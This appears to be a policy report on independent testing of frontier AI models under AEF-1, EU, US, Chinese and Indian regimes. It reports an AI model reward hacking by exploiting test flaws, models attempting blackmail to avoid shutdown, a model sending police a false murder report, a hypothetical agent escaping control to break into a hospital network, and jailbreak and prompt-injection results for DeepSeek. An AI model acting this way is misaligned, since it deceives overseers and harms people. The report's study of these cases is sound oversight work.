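In December 2025, several private evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum and published a standard for their dealings with developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) identifies it as *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues. Adan and colleagues group its requirements under four conditions. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, explains how it tries to meet these conditions.

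#### Access

An evaluator needs at least to be able to ask the model its own questions, and ideally to inspect its internals. SecureBio asks for two versions of the model, one as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards, and one without safety filters or safety training. The first shows what an ordinary user could do, and the second shows what someone could do after defeating the safeguards. If SecureBio's access was too limited to judge something relevant, it says so in its public report. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 requires "sufficient" access without specifying which kind of access each evaluation needs.

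#### Resources

An evaluator needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly. Apollo's three days with Astra were probably not enough, since Apollo cited the short window as a reason not to read much into its results.

#### Analytic autonomy

The evaluator, not the developer, should control the scope, methods and presentation of the results. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but it does not let them remove unfavourable findings. If it redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

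OpenAI's right to approve publications is hard to reconcile with this condition. The company says it reviews them for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpts do not limit approval to those grounds. The Astra card does contain several findings that a company determined to hide bad news would have left out. Still, readers of an approved report cannot know whether the developer asked for changes unless the evaluator is free to mention them.

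#### Transparency

Evaluators should disclose enough about their methods for readers to interpret the results. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the tools and settings, the scores, and which model versions it had access to and when. It keeps some questions entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so that they cannot train a model to pass the tests.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case that shows why such detail matters. METR at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Both figures came from the same runs, and a reader given only one would not know how much the estimate depended on whether those successes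 were counted.

AEF-1's named authors include people whom Brundage and colleagues list as staff of METR, Transluce and AVERI, all of which evaluate AI or promote auditing. Staff authorship does not commit an organisation to the standard, so SecureBio's published statement is firmer evidence of adoption. A developer's agreement matters as much, because evaluators depend on the developer for more time or a model without safeguards. If the developer refuses, an evaluator can only report the limitation or decline the work.

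Adan and colleagues identify a more basic limit, which is that AEF-1 helps only evaluators that already have access. It can improve the terms of Apollo's next contract, but it cannot help a specialist in Kiswahili or child safety get a first contract.

### What developers and auditors ask for

The Frontier Model Forum approaches outside testing from the developer's side and gives it three purposes.

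**Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can rerun selected tests, review their design, or examine whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims. Reruns are most useful when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold.

**Robustness** means using different methods to answer the question. The assessor designs its own tests or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. UK AISI did this in its simulated hacking exercise for Astra.

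In **supplementation**, an outside evaluator provides skills or staff that the developer lacks. SecureBio's virology questions are an example. The evaluator helps the company test its model and need not reach an independent verdict.

Reruns and new methods can both serve as replication, and the Forum leaves the mix to each developer.

For their audits of whole companies, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

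- At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all developers of advanced models.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information and a wider view of risks across the company, so they need to take less on trust. They propose it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
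- AAL-3 goes further in checking what the company claims, but neither the technology nor the organisations needed for it are ready.
- AAL-4, also out of reach at present, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to change their conclusions.

They also want findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. Under that rule, UK AISI's finding on GPT-5.5's safeguards would have expired when OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the changed safeguards would have needed their own test.

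The three schemes ask for different things:

| | AEF-1 | Frontier Model Forum | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One third-party evaluation | Outside help with a developer's risk assessment | The company's systems, security and decisions |
| Access | At least open-ended queries, with enough time and computing power | The minimum needed for the purpose | More non-public information at higher levels |
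| Control of methods | Evaluator | Assessor for robustness; developer's own methods under review for confirmation | Auditor |
| Reporting | Evaluator controls the presentation | Full reporting within confidentiality agreements | Standard reports, redacted for the public where necessary |

The gpt-oss review counts as confirmation for the Frontier Model Forum, but reviewers who only read OpenAI's records would not have had the open-ended access that AEF-1 requires. A developer can therefore truthfully report "third-party assessment" even when no third party has tested the model.

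### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tried using a competitor as an outside evaluator. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

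OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to some jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall. It was more worried by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with harmful requests. In Anthropic's most contrived scenarios, every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated person to avoid being shut down.

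A rival developer has staff and computing power that small evaluators lack and no reason to flatter the company it tests, but it may have a reason to be harsh. Each company also knew its own models far better than the other's, and OpenAI said the exercise was not meant to provide exact comparisons. All the models were already on sale, so nothing either company found could delay a launch, and either could have ended the arrangement at any time. Two developers may also overlook the same problems or share a commercial interest in lenient standards. The exercise produced useful replications and new test ideas, but it could not replace an evaluator without a competing product.

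Testing by competitors does not seem to have become routine. OpenAI did not mention it when describing its outside testing three months later, and Anthropic is not among the evaluators in the alignment section of the Astra card.

### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some decline payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other engagements, and states in each public report which arrangement applied.

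Paying an evaluator regardless of the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that uses a developer's models for free still depends on that developer. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money for as long as the grant lasts. They treat company credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

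Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic grants unpredictable and too small for the demand, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also recommend standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. These terms address the developer's power to choose its auditor, which remains even when the payment is fair.

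### Developers as coordinators

Developers already do much of the coordinating that institutes and private evaluators find difficult. A developer knows every outside test it has arranged for a model, so it can avoid duplication and look for gaps. OpenAI describes the tests it arranged for GPT-5 as "coordinated". OpenAI also influences how evaluators test. In May 2026, it said that it was giving them guidance on elicitation and asking those who measure capability to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. This should stop evaluators from underestimating a model because they used poor software, but any fault in Codex would affect them all.

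The objection to developers coordinating evaluations is that they have a stake in the outcome. A developer could assign a sensitive subject to a weak evaluator, allow only three days for testing, or assign the subject to nobody, and outsiders would have trouble telling a deliberate gap from a busy schedule. The Astra card shows that readers must rely on the developer, or on candid evaluators, to learn what went untested. It is not evidence that OpenAI deliberately left gaps.

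Developers can reply that nobody else could choose the evaluators, because only they know when a model will be ready, and launch dates change. They also have to protect the model. Charnock and colleagues accept that an evaluator with deep access might learn how to bypass safeguards or work out details of a model's design, and that supervising visitors takes up staff time. UK AISI's incident in July 2026 showed that a tester can also lose control of the model it is testing.

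These are good reasons for a developer to control the calendar and the security arrangements, but weaker reasons for it to choose the evaluator, define the subject and approve the report. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, access limited to what each task needs, secure rooms for reading documents, and one staff member to handle the evaluator's requests. With those safeguards, a developer could set the dates and leave more of the other choices to someone else.

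Even a fair developer could coordinate tests only of its own models. OpenAI's Codex baseline applies to OpenAI's models, and another company can ask for something different. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticizes the practice of citing scores side by side when inconsistent methods make them hard to compare, and argues that third parties should take over the measurements from developers. An evaluator that works with several companies can apply the same test to all their models if each company grants it access.

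## Overlapping testing rules in the European Union and the United States

The European Union has a binding law for the most advanced models, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing, while California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own laws. A single model can fall under all of these regimes.

### What the EU requires of developers

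The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out the Act's evaluation rule, which requires developers to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods and document their attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, gained the power to impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

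Most of the detail on what a good evaluation involves is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI rather than in the Act. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Developers that do not sign it must show that they comply by other adequate means.

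The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power, time and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, while Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

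The same conditions apply to outside evaluators, whom signatories must involve for each systemic risk unless one of two exceptions applies:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The developer must know the earlier model in detail, so in practice it will usually be one of its own.
- The developer searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

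Developers apply these exceptions themselves and justify them to the AI Office afterwards. They also choose the evaluator. The chapter requires that evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but does not specify when a fee makes an evaluator financially dependent. The requirement would be hard to apply to a small non-profit that gets most of its income from one company.

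Evaluators have stronger rights after a model is released. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. This is much better than OpenAI's right to approve publications. The "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

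Each signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains all relevant evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore see the full results only after launch. A developer does not need the office's approval to release a model.

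### What the AI Office may test itself

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model when a developer's information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

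When these conditions are met, the Commission can demand more access than almost any outside evaluator gets by agreement. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the developer cannot watch the test and learn the questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

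The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contract they have had with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could be awkward because private evaluators gained much of their experience with unreleased models through these contracts.

The larger constraint is staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and cited UK AISI's faster hiring and higher pay as an example to follow.

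In late August 2026 the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, some of which covered independent evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Office does not appear to have tested a model under its new powers yet.

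### How Brussels and the national authorities divide the work

EU law settles who supervises general-purpose models, a question the Network leaves to its members. Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises them. Amendments adopted in July 2026 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) give the Office sole charge of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by another company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

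National authorities supervise most other AI systems. They also supervise some that would otherwise go to the AI Office, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. If a national authority wants the Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has four months to say whether it will. This arrangement prevents two authorities from investigating the same system, but a slow or understaffed Office could leave a national authority waiting while a problem continues.

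Not all of the Act applies yet:

| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Office may test general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images | In force since 2 December 2026 |
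| Rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

### Federal testing in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House had completed the framework by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are meant to take place before release, but developers can decline them.

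Several federal bodies help test AI models or respond to the results. CAISI tests models under its agreements with developers. In November 2024 its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, set up the TRAINS taskforce to test models for national-security risks. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* lists members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The institute coordinated the group as its chair, and the members contributed their own expertise and equipment. It is unclear whether TRAINS is still active.

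In his June order, Trump also told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share software weaknesses. One aim was to avoid duplicated effort, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The group deals with weaknesses that models find and does not decide who tests the models.

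None of these agencies appears to direct the others' testing. The President can instruct all of them, as the June order shows, so the federal government could appoint a lead much more easily than ten countries could.

#### The task force and incident reports

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI strategy. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

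Developers had been slow to disclose what their agents had done. Anthropic took more than two months to tell Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false murder report. Around 9 October, the task force told the industry to report incidents involving runaway agents to federal authorities immediately or face the consequences. TRT Haber's Turkish report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* dates the instruction to 10 October and treats it as the end of voluntary reporting.

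Developers have good reason to take a warning from the White House seriously, but it is not yet a reporting rule with a defined trigger, deadline and penalty. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. On 17 October, Clayton described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, and on 12 November the members discussed progress towards national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

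In late September, the administration also reached a voluntary accord with AI executives under which outside auditors assess the safety of AI systems. Trump called the commitments "morally binding".

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers of advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

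New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A short deadline gets a warning out sooner, while a longer one gives the company time to find out what happened. The EU's Code provides some of both benefits through a quick first report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

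Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. All three states' laws require developers to publish and report information, but the states do not test models themselves.

A developer can probably write one framework for all of these regimes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for an imaginary company, draws mainly on the EU's Code and also on SB 53. It shows that one document can combine the two sets of requirements, but no regulator has ruled that it would satisfy both.

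### One model released in February 2028

Suppose a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code releases its most capable model worldwide on 1 February 2028, and the rules have not changed since December 2026.

Before release, the developer tests the model for the Code's four risks and uses the same results in its American safety reports. It hires outside evaluators for each risk, because the model is too capable for the "similarly safe" exception. It also agrees to a federal hacking test by CAISI. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator doesn't exclude government institutes, so the developer could offer CAISI's test as its outside evaluation for cyberattacks. But it would have to describe the test in its Model Report, which American secrecy law might prevent. The Code allows redactions that national-security law requires, but the developer might still have to pay for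 a second hacking test that it could show to EU regulators.

The AI Office receives the Model Report at release on 1 February, or an interim version then and the full report by 22 February. The Office may be satisfied with the report, ask questions or test the model itself. If it tests the model, no rule requires it to accept CAISI's result or requires CAISI to share its test.

A German bank then starts using a credit-scoring system that another company built on the model. A national authority supervises that system under the high-risk rules, which have applied since December 2027. The authority can use the developer's documentation of the model, but someone still has to check how the scoring system treats applicants. A hospital device built on the same model would not come under the corresponding rules until August 2028.

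**After an incident.** At noon on Wednesday 1 March, the developer learns that an agent running on the model has escaped its operator's control and broken into a hospital network, and that a patient has been injured. The developer has already shut the agent down, so there is no continuing danger. It now has four deadlines:

| Recipient | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Federal authorities | Immediately, by the task force's instruction | 1 March |
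| New York | 72 hours | Noon on 4 March |
| AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 March |
| California | 15 days | 16 March |

The EU deadline would be two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Without the injury, the break-in could still count as a serious incident in the EU, but might not meet California's definition, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. One investigation can supply the facts for all four reports, but the developer's lawyers have to decide separately whether each is due.

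During the year, an independent auditor examines the developer under the Illinois law. The same auditor could probably do the assessment promised in the White House accord, and its findings could be used in the yearly framework review that the EU's Code requires. The audit would not count as an outside evaluation of the model unless the auditor also tested the model.

| Work | Could be shared under present rules | Could not be shared |
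|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Yes, in reports to the EU and the states | |
| Private outside evaluation | Yes, if the contract lets the developer pass it on | Details that the evaluator keeps secret |
| CAISI's hacking test | Possibly, as an outside evaluation under the Code | Results that national-security law protects |
| AI Office's own test | Conclusions that it chooses to publish | Business secrets obtained in formal proceedings |
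| National check of a credit-scoring system | Documents about the underlying model | The check of the system itself |
| Incident investigation | The facts | The legal decision on whether each report is due |
| Illinois audit | Probably, with the accord and the EU framework review | It cannot replace a test of the model |

Developers do most of the sharing and can send their own results to anyone. Regulators have much less freedom to pass on what they receive. California could remove one duplicate reporting requirement, because SB 53 lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal rule at least as strict as the state's, but no such federal rule exists yet.

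### Waste or protection?

One argument against overlap is that few people can do this work. If a few hundred specialists evaluate the most advanced models, repeating a hacking test only because the first is secret takes some of them away from a risk that nobody has examined. Each extra tester also adds to the security risk. During an incident, the engineers who understand the problem may have to respond to four authorities while still trying to fix it. EU lawmakers accepted a version of the case against overlap in July, when they wrote that supervision should not create overlaps or divergent enforcement.

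In the 2028 example, though, most of the overlap is in paperwork. Only the developer, its outside evaluators and CAISI are certain to test the model. The AI Office may also test it, but the states will not. Common forms and definitions would therefore remove much of the burden without cancelling any tests.

The case for overlap is that any one of these regulators could fail. The AI Office has legal powers but few evaluators, and it works under pressure from a US President who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the EU fined Google. CAISI has a small budget and no power to compel developers. The federal task force could lose interest after it reports in February. With several authorities, a developer that wanted to hide an incident would have to mislead or ignore all of them. This matters because, as CNA reports, AI companies disclosed some of the 2026 incidents only after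 independent researchers had found them.

But the protection is weaker than the number of regulators suggests, because most of them read the same evidence. Suppose that a developer's tests miss a dangerous fault with probability *q*, and that a regulator reading an accurate report overlooks a fault it describes with probability *m*. If *n* regulators read the report independently, the chance that all of them miss the fault is *q* + (1 − *q*)*m*^*n*. If *q* is 20% and *m* is 30%, both invented values, one regulator would miss the fault 44% of the time and three would all miss it about 22% of the time. Adding more regulators could not bring the figure below 20%, because in those cases the fault is not in the report. Adding a separate test that misses 30% of faults to a single regulator's review would lower the figure from 44% to about 13%, if their errors were independent.

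In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and their co-signatories make the related complaint that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results. Based on the figures above, that would do more good than having another authority receive the same report. Incident reports are different, since a regulator that gets one within 72 hours can warn others while a slower authority is still waiting. There is a good case for keeping several recipients for incident reports, preferably with one form and one definition of an incident.

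## China, India and testing outside the network

China and India have each created a counterpart to the institutes in the Network, but neither country is a member. China's absence matters more for testing, because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. Anyone can test these models without permission, so American and British institutes examine them regularly without working with Chinese evaluators.

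### China's shared institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight existing bodies, debuted in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists the eight as Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad and did not test models itself.

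During 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's institute. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose one of them, but the coalition did not include every contender. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the member list omits the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Beijing-AISI's director, Zeng Yi, is also a professor at the Institute of Automation, which is a member.

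No member formally leads the association, but Singer and colleagues regard Tsinghua as its centre. The association uses a Tsinghua address and phone number and draws many of its experts from the university. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety. It may be there to provide administrative support, as it does for more than 20 industry bodies, or to represent industry's interests. Neither role appears to include the power to assign tests.

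### Who tests in China

Three of the members do most of the association's testing: the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing academy and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the two bodies linked to the industry ministry. Since April 2024, CAICT has run a safety benchmark with an industry alliance that helps recruit companies. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT reported in July 2025 on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

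CAICT publishes most of its results without naming the models, which makes them less useful to anyone choosing a model. It invited companies to register for its 2026 tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. It therefore relies on developers to volunteer, as the British and American institutes do.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the Shanghai laboratory names the models it examines, which include open and proprietary models from Chinese and American developers. It also looks at whether larger models, or those with stronger reasoning, carry particular risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise outside the association's founding group, compares models over time. Its platform, described in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks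 in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Chinese law requires less testing for these extreme risks than one might expect from the number of evaluators. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to assess their services, but Singer and colleagues say these assessments mostly concern politically sensitive content. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, cited in ChinAI, says Chinese regulation of the most advanced models does not require regular attempts to make them misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reporting to the government.

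### India's hub and its partners

India announced its institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects under the government's AI programme. Each partner sets up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell". The hub divides the work among the cells and can revise their assignments as needs change, according to IndiaAI's call for partners.

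The Indian hub therefore leads its own group, unlike CnAISDA. Its authority covers only the work its partners have agreed to do for it. The call emphasises domestic research and training more than tests of unreleased models. Singer and colleagues also point out that India's announcement did not mention the possibility of losing control of advanced AI, a central concern of the first institutes.

India took part in some of the early diplomacy that led to the Network, joining the ministerial statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) read this as a sign of political interest in a national institute. India had no institute when the Network first met that November, but this cannot fully explain India's absence from the Network, because Australia joined before it had an institute. Neither India nor the Network appears to have published a reason.

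India and the Network are still in contact, and the Network's members planned to continue their discussions at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. But India is not a member, so it cannot propose tests or offer annotators through the Network, even though the Network's automated scoring was unreliable in Hindi and Telugu. Under the hub model, India could stay outside the Network and assign that problem to a partner with the right language skills.

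### American and British tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In its first evaluation of them, in September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

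By 2026, the main question was how far the Chinese models trailed American ones. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%.

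CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a fault in its own setup less likely. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited its model, or the model may have learned from public questions during training. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check, because CAISI keeps it secret.

CAISI combined results from many tests by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*)). CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the data, then converted ability into points so that every extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

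The British institute measured hacking alone. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. It also describes their performance in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. CAISI completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, so the two institutes' findings can be set side by side:

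| Model | Evaluator and subject | Closest earlier closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
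| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

CAISI (2026) and UK AISI both reported in July that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's, which is a useful replication. UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4 Pro, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when it was released. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to elicit the models' full abilities, so it may have slightly underestimated both.

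The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can monitor a closed model's users and withdraw the model if necessary, but once a model's parameters are public, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

#### The joint test of Kimi K3

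Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline. The assessment was close to pre-release testing of the open-weight version, although Moonshot had no duty to wait for the result. The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

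One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with an average of 20 flaws. In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger to small, poorly defended organisations but is weak evidence about well-defended ones.

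A private test in November produced a different ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security tested two newer Chinese models against five from Google, OpenAI and xAI on finding planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93% of the flaws per run, followed by GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 86% each. Each test environment had only 14 flaws, so the leader found just one more per run than the runners-up. A Security ran every model inside its own four-agent system and did not test any Anthropic models. The result is good evidence that cheap Chinese models can do this job well, but it does not overturn the institutes' broader estimates.

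### Chinese and foreign results on the same models

Direct comparisons between Chinese and foreign test results are scarce. The Shanghai laboratory tested Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and GLM-4.7, while CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2. A difference between their findings could come from the model versions as easily as from the test methods. CAICT's ratings are anonymous, so they cannot be matched to any foreign result.

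CAICT and CAISI have both tested DeepSeek R1. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", according to ChinAI. CAISI tested whether R1 and a later version could be jailbroken or diverted by malicious instructions, and whether they showed political bias. None of these tests measured what the Chinese one did, so the results neither confirm nor contradict each other.

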